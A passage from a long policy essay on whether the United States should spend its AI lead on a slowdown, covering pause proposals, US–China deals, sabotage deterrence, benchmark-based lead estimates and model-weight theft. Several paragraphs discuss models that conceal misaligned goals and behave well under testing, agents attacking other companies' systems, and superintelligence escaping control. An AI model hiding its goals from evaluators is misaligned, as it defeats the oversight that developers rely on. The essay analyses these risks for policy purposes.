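The size of the jump depends on the length of the pause. At Belrose's rate, chips become about 1.15 times better value in six months, 1.3 times in a year and 1.7 times in two years, all far less than the sixteenfold gain in her ten-year example. These figures underestimate what would accumulate, because companies would keep buying chips, and researchers would keep finding better training methods if the pause covered only the largest training runs.

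A study of other technologies by the research group AI Impacts found no clear example of such a jump. A reader replied that progress in most technologies is limited by research on the technology itself, while AI may be limited by compute, which gets cheaper whether or not anyone pauses AI. Leicht argues in *Press Play To Continue* that the main AI breakthroughs came about as early as the available hardware allowed, so little unused potential exists today, but a pause would create some.

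This is a strong objection to a long, complete stop that ends abruptly. Pacing largely avoids it, because developers keep training and using new chips, only more slowly. A government that capped compute per training run could also raise the cap in steps. If sudden jumps are the main danger, limiting recursive self-improvement may reduce it, since the speed-up Amodei reports for 2026 came without any pause.

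Belrose's broader case also rests on optimism about alignment. She wrote in 2023 that alignment research was doing well and that it was hard to see how GPT-4 could be much better aligned. In the discussion below her post, she put the risk of existential catastrophe from a technical failure of alignment at 1 to 2 percent. She put the chance that successful efforts to enforce a worldwide pause would lead to tyranny at 30 to 40 percent. On those figures, almost any strict pause looks more dangerous than going without one. The agents that attacked other companies' systems in 2026 make the 1 to 2 percent estimate harder to defend, though they caused little damage.

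### What people lose by waiting

Delay would do harm even if the leader had no rival. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he himself survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. If he is right, a year's delay would mean that many people die of diseases that could have been cured in time to save them. Collison put an economic version of the argument to him in 2025, suggesting that if AI can make the economy grow by 10 percent a year, the biggest risk may be that excessive caution slows it down.

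Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how much risk it removes. Suppose a catastrophe would deprive people of the next 50 years of benefits. Waiting one year gives up one year of benefits for certain, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 1 in 50, or 2 percentage points. Someone who puts the whole risk at 1 or 2 percent, as Belrose did, would not wait. Someone who puts it at 20 percent and thinks a year of safety work would remove a quarter of it would wait, because that lowers the risk by 5 points.

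The threshold falls if one also counts the lives a catastrophe would take, and falls much further if one counts future generations. Progress in medicine and wealth may eventually level off, and a one-year delay would then make little difference to people living centuries from now, but a catastrophe could prevent them from ever being born. Many people give the distant future much less weight, and a patient who is ill now has good reason to do so.

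Slowing frontier development would also postpone only some of the benefits, because hospitals and laboratories could keep finding uses for existing models. The loss would be whatever more capable models would have added in the meantime.

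## The case that no lead is long enough and that seeking one feeds the race

Leavy and Belrose argue against slowing down. Other critics want a slowdown longer than any lead could allow. They include Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project.

### Why a few months are not enough

Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks of AI very small. Lifland takes him to mean that a slowdown within the United States would probably be enough, since his November essay rarely mentions international coordination. Lifland thinks making the risk that small would take many years, but Kokotajlo puts the American lead over China at about six months.

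Kokotajlo's main reason, given in a podcast interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarize, is that some failures stay hidden. A capable model with the wrong goals may understand its situation and behave well until it no longer has to. Its developers can't fix the fault by trial and error, because it doesn't show up in their tests.

Kokotajlo also expects delays to add up on the way to superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than the best humans at everything. Developers may change their basic methods several times, and each time they may have to stop, reassess and repeat some training. Safety may also take time. He compares it to seat belts and airbags, which add to the cost of a car, and thinks it is probably impossible to build an aligned superintelligence at top speed.

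He concludes that the work will probably take more than a year, and that even a decade would probably be too short for human researchers alone. He finds it plausible that a few years would be enough with a billion AI researchers of human ability, thinking 100 times as fast as people. But those AI researchers would have to be aligned already, so part of the problem has to be solved before they can help.

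These are judgements, and the one about hidden failures matters most. If researchers learned to detect concealed goals reliably, they could correct models as they went, and a lead of some months would be worth much more.

### Plan A and Plan B

In July 2026 Kokotajlo, Lifland and four co-authors published the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project does not expect the winner of a race to have much of a lead or to slow down alone. *AI 2040* compares five policies, which Kokotajlo explained to Lawfare in August.

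| Plan | What the United States does | Deal with China |
|---|---|---|
| D | Races at full speed | No |
| C | Slows down by a few months, keeping ahead of China | No |
| B | Slows down and also holds China back | No |
| A | Slows down together with China, with inspections | Yes |
| S | Shuts development down together with China | Yes |

Plan B could mean stricter export controls, cyber sabotage or, at the extreme, military strikes. Lifland supports it only as a last resort, if his early pause and the negotiations for Plan A or Plan S fail.

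So Lifland's plan also needs a lead. The lead in the surgical pause has to cover all the safety work, while Lifland's has to cover the opening pause and the negotiations, with whatever remains held in reserve in case the negotiations fail.

Under Plan A, all new AI research and training would take place in data centers open to inspectors from several countries, and developers would publish what they did there. Data centers that only serve customers would stay private, but the connections between their chips would be too slow for efficient training. The two governments do not trust each other, so each needs to be able to see whether the other is cheating. Plan A estimates that about 99 percent of the relevant compute is in large data centers that countries could declare, and that inspection equipment would add at most 1 percent to the cost of a new one. Publishing the research would also let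 other companies and countries catch up, so the United States would be giving up its lead on purpose.

Belrose's objection about stored-up computing power applies strongly here, because chips would accumulate for a decade. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times the compute makes AI research about three times as fast, and a hundred times the compute about ten times as fast. If the deal collapsed after compute had grown a hundredfold, a final stretch that once took a year would take about five weeks. He proposes fitting the new data centers with switches that let either government destroy them. If the governments distrusted the switches, the United States could build its data centers in Mongolia and China could build its in Canada, where the rival government could easily seize them.

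The authors put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5 to 20 percent. Kokotajlo thinks that even under Plan A the risk of total catastrophe would be about 15 percent. A 5 to 20 percent chance of ten extra years averages six months to two years, close to what a lead might provide. The comparison favours Plan A only if the later years of a delay are worth at least as much as the first few months, as Kokotajlo believes.

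### How rivals see an attempt to win

Trying to get ahead may also make the situation more dangerous, because rivals respond to it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) starts from two assumptions that supporters of a race to superintelligence rely on. One is that the first country to build it gains a decisive military advantage, one that defeats even nuclear deterrence. The other is that governments understand this and act to protect their own survival. But China and Russia would understand it too, so they might see an American project as a threat to their existence and attack its data centers and chip factories before it was finished, hoping to keep the war limited.

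If China were six months ahead, rumours of much stronger secret models were reaching Washington, and Beijing refused to talk about AI, some American officials would want to issue an ultimatum, and a few might want to strike. In the real situation, China might still decide not to attack for fear of American retaliation, but it would hardly regard an American lead as a safety margin.

Better security doesn't remove the problem. If spies can steal the leader's work, the rival keeps pace and the leader has little lead to spend on caution. If they can't, the rival may see force as the only way to stop the leader. Katzke and Futerman doubt that the leader could hide its progress, given the data centers and electricity it would need. A rival might not attack if it expected to win, but it would expect that only if the race were so close that the leader had no time for caution.

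The surgical pause looks risky on this account. It would keep the leader just short of a decisive system for many months, giving its rival a reason to attack and time to prepare. The argument is much weaker if AI brings gradual advantages that rivals can match, as Arbel and Tokson expect. Katzke and Futerman themselves do not object to the United States keeping a general technological advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the more specific danger that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war.

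### Why two rivals might both hold back

People often compare a race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the comparison to AI companies. Katzke and Futerman think the race to superintelligence is better described as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race.

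In their numerical example, each country scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better when

10p > 1 + p, or p > 1/9.

A country would need to be only about 11 percent confident in its rival, so even unreliable inspections could be enough.

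How much a government must trust its rival before it holds back from racing depends on how highly it values winning alone. Katzke and Futerman score winning alone at 2 because they think the winner would risk war, loss of control and the end of its own democracy. At a score of 8, a country would need 33 percent confidence that its rival would also hold back. At 10 or more, it would race whatever the rival did. Hegseth, who thinks moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment, would presumably choose a high score.

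They give another example of why a government might race despite knowing the danger. Suppose the United States believes that its own superintelligence would have a 10 percent chance of escaping control, and that China has a 20 percent chance of building one if the United States holds back. If it considers both outcomes equally bad, it will build. Inspections that lowered the chance of China building one to 5 percent would reverse the decision. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

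### The threat of sabotage

Alexandr Wang took out a newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win the AI war, but by March 2025 he was warning against one way of trying to win it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) oppose an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence. They argue that China could easily see the site by satellite and would not wait for the United States either to dominate it or to lose control of the system. They expect rivals to disable the project of any country that tries to monopolize advanced AI, and call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

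Rivals could begin by spying, then tamper with training so that the finished model performs badly. They could escalate to open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, and finally to missile strikes on data centers. Defence would be difficult because nobody can currently protect a data center above ground from hypersonic missiles, and building one underground can take three to five times as long.

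Under such a standoff, neither side could turn a lead into dominance, and both would have to slow down. *Against racing to AGI* counts this as an advantage over an ordinary race, in which each side tries to slow only the other. Either side could also use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect a voluntary moratorium to work without that threat, because militaries want the same dangerous abilities that are supposed to trigger the pause.

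The standoff might not be stable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that it requires each side to be able to see and sabotage the other's projects. If developers learned to resist hacking and other covert sabotage, the threat would rest on missiles, a situation *Against racing to AGI* considers dangerously unstable. Covert sabotage might also fail to deter a country because training runs often fail on their own. The country might not realize it had been attacked, and would then have no reason to stop.

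The precedents in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* include Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work and cyberattacks on the nuclear programs of Iran and North Korea. Each attacker was already at war with its target or far stronger than it, so these cases show little about how the United States and China would treat each other.

### Whether anyone should trust the leader

A lead could also be dangerous even if the leader succeeded in making its AI safe. The AI Futures Project warns that a tiny group, or one person, might then control the world's only superintelligent systems for some months. Katzke and Futerman argue that a system able to defeat foreign armies would give the people controlling it similar power over their own country, and that a race would lead them to build it quickly, in secret and without public input.

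The leader's rivals have little reason to expect restraint. Katzke and Futerman quote a 2024 essay in which Amodei hoped democracies would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and perhaps an "eternal 1991," the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Amodei now wants American companies to use their lead partly for safety, but Beijing cannot check that intention in advance.

The American public has the same difficulty with the companies. Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere, but notes that his September proposals all benefit Anthropic, and expects the company to revise any that get in its way. He especially doubts the evaluators Amodei wants to place inside AI companies. If they earn much less than the staff around them, he expects them to apply for jobs there. If their pay is similar, it will come from funders who are heavily invested in Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen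 auditing Enron.

In November Amodei proposed that the law require every frontier company to admit evaluators, and that the government be able to block dangerous training and releases. This answers Karpf's complaint about voluntary oversight, but not his question about who would pay the evaluators.

Amodei believes a leader pulls others towards safer practices, because competitors copy Anthropic to attract staff and customers. Mowshowitz replies that a company can set such an example from second place.

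### The employee letter of July 2026

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier." Mowshowitz gives its full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wrote that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They said society might need to buy time, but that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development," but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

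Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it. By the first evening, about 10 percent of Anthropic employees had signed, as had about 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants AI development stopped, found the wording too mild. He compared AI to a bridge whose engineers could not agree whether its chance of collapse was 2 percent or 90 percent, and said the authorities would close such a bridge at once.

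The letter, written by people who work for the companies that are ahead, supports the argument that a leader will not slow down by itself. It doesn't say how long a slowdown should last or whether a lead is worth having. Largely in response, Kokotajlo raised his estimate for Plan A from 15 to 18 percent and lowered his estimate for a race at full speed from 30 to 20 percent.

### Bargaining from strength

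People who favour a lead can accept that an agreement would be better and still want the lead as a way to get one. Anthropic expects a large lead to make talks with China more productive. The reasoning is that China will accept limits only if it expects to lose a race without them. Supporters of chip export controls therefore want to relax them only as part of a treaty. The nine-to-one American advantage in compute that Parrack estimates would be a strong bargaining position.

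China might not accept a deal that preserves that advantage. alesziegler, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that China has caught up in many technologies since 1990. He sees no reason for its leaders to settle for second place and considers an equal limit on both countries much more likely. If he is right, the United States could use its lead to get an agreement but would have to give up that lead as part of the deal, much as in Plan A.

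Kokotajlo also thinks that a leader can get a deal by restraining itself, and sees American nuclear agreements with the Soviet Union as a partial precedent. He now regrets that in *AI 2040* nothing important happens until there is a deal with China. He wants the United States to regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He expects an American slowdown to slow Chinese developers too, a view he shares with *America First*.

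The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reports that by September 2026, fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two presidents' next meeting. The United States was ahead at the time, as supporters of a lead can point out, but the new pressure for talks came from concern about the technology, which both countries can share whoever is ahead.

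A better test would be for the United States to offer a small limit that inspectors could check, without demanding that China accept chip controls. If China matched it, the case for restraint would be stronger, but if China used the time only to catch up, that would strengthen the case for bargaining from a larger lead. Governments could also cheaply test whether inspectors can detect hidden training by having one team try to conceal a training run in a cooperating data center while another looks for it.

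Researchers could test the argument about length by training models to conceal harmful goals and giving other teams a few months to find and remove them. If the teams usually succeeded, even with models as capable as their own best researchers, a lead of six months or a year could be long enough to matter. If they usually failed, or could not tell whether they had succeeded, Kokotajlo's estimate of many years would be much more convincing.

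## How large leads are and whether the leader can tell

Amodei says the American lead over China rarely exceeds six to twelve months, and Kokotajlo puts it at about six months. Outsiders can check these estimates because developers release models that anyone can test.

### How researchers measure a lead

Researchers give many models the same tests, called benchmarks, and combine each model's results into one score. To measure how far a rival lags, they find when the leader first released a model that scored at least as high as the rival's new model, and count the time between the two releases.

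The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka applied this method to open-weight models in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), using scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, the best of these models was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Raschka found that a model from Anthropic had reached Kimi's level 64 days before Moonshot published the weights. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days, because 29 more days had passed without a better open-weight model. A lag is shortest on the day a rival releases a model, and it grows by one day each day until the next release.

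Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses a different rule to compare the United States and China. For each day since 2023, it takes the best Chinese score and finds the last day on which the best American score was no higher. Suppose the leader reaches 100 points in January and 120 in May, and the rival reaches 100 in June. Raschka would count from January and get a lead of five months. Epoch would count from May and get one month, but a day earlier, when the rival was still below 100, it would have got five. Averaging over many days evens out much of this difference.

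CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, combines benchmarks with a method from school examinations. It treats each model as a student with ability θ and each task as a question with difficulty δ. The model's chance of solving the task is then

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties by finding the values that best fit all the results. It puts them on a scale where a 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 on this scale and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that the DeepSeek model solves half the time.

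### How far behind Chinese models are

The table gives recent estimates for general ability. They include CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a model from another Chinese company, and an estimate in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese and best US models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
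| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and US models | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka, November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | About 2 months at release |

The shorter lags further down the table do not show that China is catching up, because the rows use different tests and rules. Raschka's series, which uses one index throughout, has no clear trend. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November.

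Half of the rows compare open-weight models with closed ones, which developers keep on their own servers. This was a good substitute for comparing China with the United States while Chinese developers published the weights of nearly all their best models. Anthropic reports that Chinese developers now seem to be keeping their best models to themselves. If so, the comparison is becoming less reliable, and China may be closer to the United States than its open-weight models suggest.

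### How far apart American companies are

Leads between American companies are shorter. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5 has 150 points. As of May 2026, OpenAI's best public model had 159.4, Google's 156.6, Anthropic's 156.2 and Meta's 155.1. Epoch AI found that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. At that rate, the other three companies were two to four months behind OpenAI.

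Even those small differences may not be real. Epoch's uncertainty range is 155.8 to 167.5 for OpenAI's model and 153.1 to 164.1 for Anthropic's, so Anthropic could have been level or ahead. On the same scores, Google took first place in November 2025, OpenAI in December, Google again in February and OpenAI again in March. Whether OpenAI overtook Google in December depends on which version of the index is used. An earlier version put Google's Gemini 3 Pro two points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, while the later version puts it 0.3 points behind.

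### Why the figures can mislead

All these estimates compare models that developers have released, and developers often have stronger ones that they haven't. Suppose the leader keeps a finished model for a months before release and the rival keeps its own for b months. The rival's true lag is then

public lag + a − b.

Suppose a rival releases a comparable model four months after the leader does. If the leader waited three months to release its model and the rival waited one, the true lag is six months. A leader that holds models back for testing longer than its rival does therefore looks less far ahead than it is. CAISI's tests illustrate how much this can matter. On a benchmark for writing software attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent, GPT-5.5 scored 41 percent, and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had first released only to selected partners, scored 57 percent. The leader can only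 estimate its true lead, because it knows how long it holds its own models back but has to guess how long its rival does.

Public tests can also make a lead look smaller than it is, because copies of their questions can end up in a model's training data and developers can deliberately train on similar questions. DeepSeek's V4 Pro looked about two months behind American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but eight months behind on CAISI's. CAISI had committed to its list of tests before seeing any results, and the list included some that developers could not have trained on. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

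Easy tests hide differences between strong models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the gap between the top American and Chinese models had almost closed, and Caixin Global (2026) put the remaining gap at 2.7 percent. But when both models are close to full marks, a small difference in score can mean a lead of many months. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro got 97 percent on a high-school mathematics competition and GPT-5.5 got 100. On a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, DeepSeek got 44 percent and GPT-5.5 got 78. The research firm SemiAnalysis tries to avoid this problem by judging each generation of models on the tests of its own time.

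Converting points into months is also difficult. Epoch AI puts the average gap between open-weight and closed models in 2026 at eight points and four months. At the usual rate of 14 points a year, an eight-point gain would take nearly seven months. Eight points also separate GPT-5 from GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months later.

Leads also differ from skill to skill. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was about three months behind in general ability. In UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers asked it to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. It never gained full control of its target, while the strongest models did so in 20 cases on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got through 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest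 American models. But it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, so it already had some of the dangerous skill despite the large average gap.

For GLM-5.2, CAISI found the opposite pattern, with a shorter lag in hacking (four months) than overall (six). The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that leading open models were four to seven months behind in hacking, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (reported in the newsletter Import AI, 2026). Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a slightly longer lag for a later model, GLM-5.3. A leader that worries mainly about cyberattacks should plan around the hacking lag rather than the overall one.

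### What a lead is worth when progress speeds up

The lags above measure how long ago the leader was where the rival is now. Someone deciding whether to slow down needs to know how long the rival will take to reach the leader's present level. These times are equal only if both sides move at the same steady speed.

In autumn 2026 METR, the nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and that METR guessed AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI alone sped up progress by a factor of 1.7.

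A leader working at twice the old pace does in six months what used to take a year, so a rival six months behind that still works at the old pace needs a year to reach the leader's current level. Across METR's range for the speedup, the rival would need between about eight and eighteen months. If the rival has sped up just as much as the leader, it needs only six. METR's estimate covers only Anthropic, and there is no comparable figure for Chinese developers, so an American leader doesn't know which of these cases applies.

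The uncertainty is even larger for a leader that slows down. Suppose Anthropic cut its speed by half. If its normal pace is twice that of a rival still working at the old rate, it would then match the rival's pace and keep its whole lead. If its normal pace is only 1.3 times the rival's, a rival six months behind would catch up in about 22 months. If the rival has sped up as much as Anthropic had, it would catch up in 12 months.

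Faster progress also makes a lead harder to use for caution. Mozilla estimates that closed models can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as those open models can complete, because the length of task models can handle doubles every 5.5 months and open models are 4.4 months behind. If the doubling time halved, the same 4.4-month lead would mean tasks about three times as long. A six-month lead would still give human safety researchers six months of working days, but they would have more new abilities to test. They would keep up only if AI sped up their work as much as it sped up capabilities research.

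The people who follow this most closely did not expect the acceleration. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive forecast from Lifland and colleagues had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November 2026 below 4 percent. The value of a lead can apparently change by a factor of two before anyone measures the change.

### The lead in compute

The American lead in compute is much larger than the American lead in models and easier to estimate, since companies report chip sales and data centers are hard to hide. According to an analysis of production plans cited by Anthropic, the Chinese company Huawei would make 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. These figures cover only new production, so they exclude American chips that China has bought or smuggled, and they leave out the chips that Google and Amazon make for themselves.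 Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and wants tighter export controls, but Parrack also estimates a large American advantage, ninefold in existing compute.

A large lead in compute has not produced an equally large lead in models. Alexander estimated that a tenfold compute advantage would give a lead of one to two years, but the measured lag is mostly between four and eight months. Anthropic attributes the difference to smuggled chips and distillation. Extra compute may also be worth less than Alexander assumed. Measures against both smuggling and distillation became stricter during 2026, and in late November Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could grow to as much as nine months.

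The lead in compute should also last longer than the lead in models. China can't quickly copy chip factories, so the United States can count on its advantage as long as it keeps the export controls.

### What past leaders knew about their leads

In 1945 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime project that built them, expected the Soviet Union to need up to twenty years to make its own, because he thought it lacked good uranium ore and the necessary industry. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw American wartime science, had told the Secretary of War in 1944 that any country with good scientific and technical resources could catch up in three or four years.

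The Soviet Union, which had help from spies, tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. Two months earlier, the Central Intelligence Agency had still thought mid-1953 the most probable date. The American government learned of the test from radioactive dust that one of its aircraft collected a few days later.

Bush and Conant estimated the American lead more accurately than Groves did, although they knew no more about the Soviet project. They asked how long a competent country would need once it knew that a bomb was possible, while Groves relied on his opinion of Soviet weaknesses. AI benchmarks give an estimate like Bush and Conant's, because they measure how long ago the leader was at the rival's level.

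Leaders have also thought they were behind. Scientists on the American atomic bomb project feared that Germany was ahead, until an intelligence team following the Allied armies in late 1944 found that the Germans had not got past early reactor experiments. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than the United States, but satellite photographs showed in 1961 that it had only a handful. A leader that makes this mistake hurries when it has time to be careful.

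In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists the dates at which countries first acquired six strategic technologies. For the first two countries they are:

| Technology | First | Second |
|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 |
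| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 |

The gap was a year or less in four of the six cases, and less than a month for human spaceflight. The longest was about five years. Which country came first can depend on what one counts. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in 1957, before the United States did, but the dates in the table are closer to when each country put such missiles into service. Six races between the same two governments are a small sample, and in all of them the runner-up was trying hard. But the runners-up in AI are also trying hard, and the measured lag there is at the short end of this range.

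### What a leader can assume

An AI company should not assume that it has any lead over its closest American competitors. The measured gaps are at most two to four months, which is less than the measurement error, and the company in first place has changed within weeks.

The United States can assume a longer lead. Every method puts the best American models ahead of the best Chinese ones, and estimates based on private tests give longer lags than the others. But the low estimates are two to four months, a Chinese developer may have an unreleased model, and nobody knows how much Chinese research has sped up. A cautious planner would count on about four months, although the true figure could well be twice that. If the American companies together kept one month in reserve, a four-month lead would let them work at half speed for six months.

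The leader doesn't have to settle the length of the slowdown at the start. Each major Chinese release gives a new measurement of the lag, so the leader could plan for six months and extend the period if the next Chinese model turned out to be far behind. The measurement would be better if CAISI or a similar body tested American models before their release, because release delays on the American side would no longer distort it. Delays on the Chinese side would still distort it until Chinese developers allowed the same kind of testing.

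## How leads leak through espionage and copying

A rival can shorten a lead without doing the research itself. It can steal the leader's model weights or the methods behind them, hire people who know those methods, read what the leader publishes, or train its own model on answers from a model the leader sells. The basic arithmetic of spending a lead assumes that the rival gets nothing from the leader, so a leader that relies on it needs to know how much leaks.

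### Stolen weights

Stealing a model's weights is the fastest way to close a gap. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills about one terabyte. A connection running at one gigabit per second can copy that in a little over two hours. Companies can protect weights by limiting how fast data leaves the machines that hold them, because at one megabit per second the same copy would take about three months.

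The best-known leaks came from people who already had access to the models. In March 2023, the weights of Meta's LLaMA model appeared on a public message board about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024, someone working for a customer of the French company Mistral posted a version of one of Mistral's models.

Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organization RAND set out five levels of protection in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each level is meant to stop attackers with a certain amount of skill and money.

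| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 experts, a year, up to $10 million |
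| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

The RAND team thought reaching level 5 would take about five years and require help from national security agencies. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted protections meant to stop criminal groups and most other attackers outside governments. It did not claim they would stop sophisticated insiders or a state that specifically targeted the company, so these protections reach level 3 at most. In August 2026 AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* still described American companies as far from secure against states.

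When a rival steals a model, the leader's lead shrinks to the progress it has made since the theft. The thief still needs chips to run the model, and the theft does not give it the training data, code or experience to build the next one. The leader may not notice the loss, because a rival that keeps the stolen model to itself will still look months behind on public benchmarks. A leader that plans a slowdown around those benchmarks could therefore slow down for longer than its real lead allows.

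### Stolen methods

Methods are easier to steal than model weights. Amodei said in March 2025 that some secrets worth $100 million are only a few lines of code.

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than a thousand confidential files between May 2022 and the spring of 2023. They covered Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. He pasted the files' contents into a notes program on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Meanwhile he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another. Google discovered the uploads only at the end of 2023, after learning that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own company. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing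 trade secrets.

One employee with ordinary access took material for about a year, and his employer didn't find out for most of another year. The case doesn't show how much time such a theft saves a rival, because there is no evidence that anyone built a competitive system from the files.

### What the Soviet atomic spies were worth

Historians have estimated how much time espionage saved the Soviet atomic bomb project. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist, worked at the American bomb laboratory at Los Alamos from August 1944. In June 1945, weeks before the first test of the plutonium bomb, he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of it. Other spies at Los Alamos, including the physicist Theodore Hall, supplied material that let Soviet scientists check his information.

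The Soviet Union's first bomb was a close copy of the American one. Its physicists had a lighter and more powerful design of their own, but Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the project for Stalin, wanted the one known to work. They tested their own design in 1951.

The US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy concluded in 1951 that spying had saved the Soviet Union at least 18 months in building an atomic bomb. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), thought the Soviet Union could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American bomb. If spying saved 18 months, it cut the American lead from about 67 months to 49, or by roughly a quarter.

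Nearly complete plans did not save the Soviets more time because their engineers still had to find uranium and make plutonium. Their first production reactor started only in June 1948, three years after Fuchs handed over the bomb design. Chips are a similar constraint in AI, since a rival that steals a training method still needs the compute to use it. The comparison is weaker for stolen weights, because the training is already done.

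American codebreakers identified Fuchs in 1949, and he confessed in January 1950. For about four years, the United States estimated its lead without knowing that the Soviet Union had the plans.

### Staff who move and research that everyone can read

People also carry methods to competitors legally when they change jobs. Yonghui Wu left Google in early 2025 to lead AI research at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, and Tencent hired Shunyu Yao from OpenAI later that year. Such moves are even easier between American companies, many of them in California, where courts do not enforce contracts that bar staff from joining a competitor. This may be partly why those companies are so closely matched. Long notice periods slow the leak. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind paid some of its British staff not to work for competitors for up to a year after leaving, by which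 time much of what they knew would be out of date.

Published research reaches everyone at once. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a 2017 paper, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. American companies now publish much less about their best models. Chinese developers publish more, and *America First* credits them with several techniques that American companies have adopted. A leader that stopped publishing would therefore keep its own research from rivals but could still use what they publish.

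### What a copier collects through distillation

Distillation does not require a spy or a defector, because the leader sells access to the model. The copier only has to send it many questions and record the answers.

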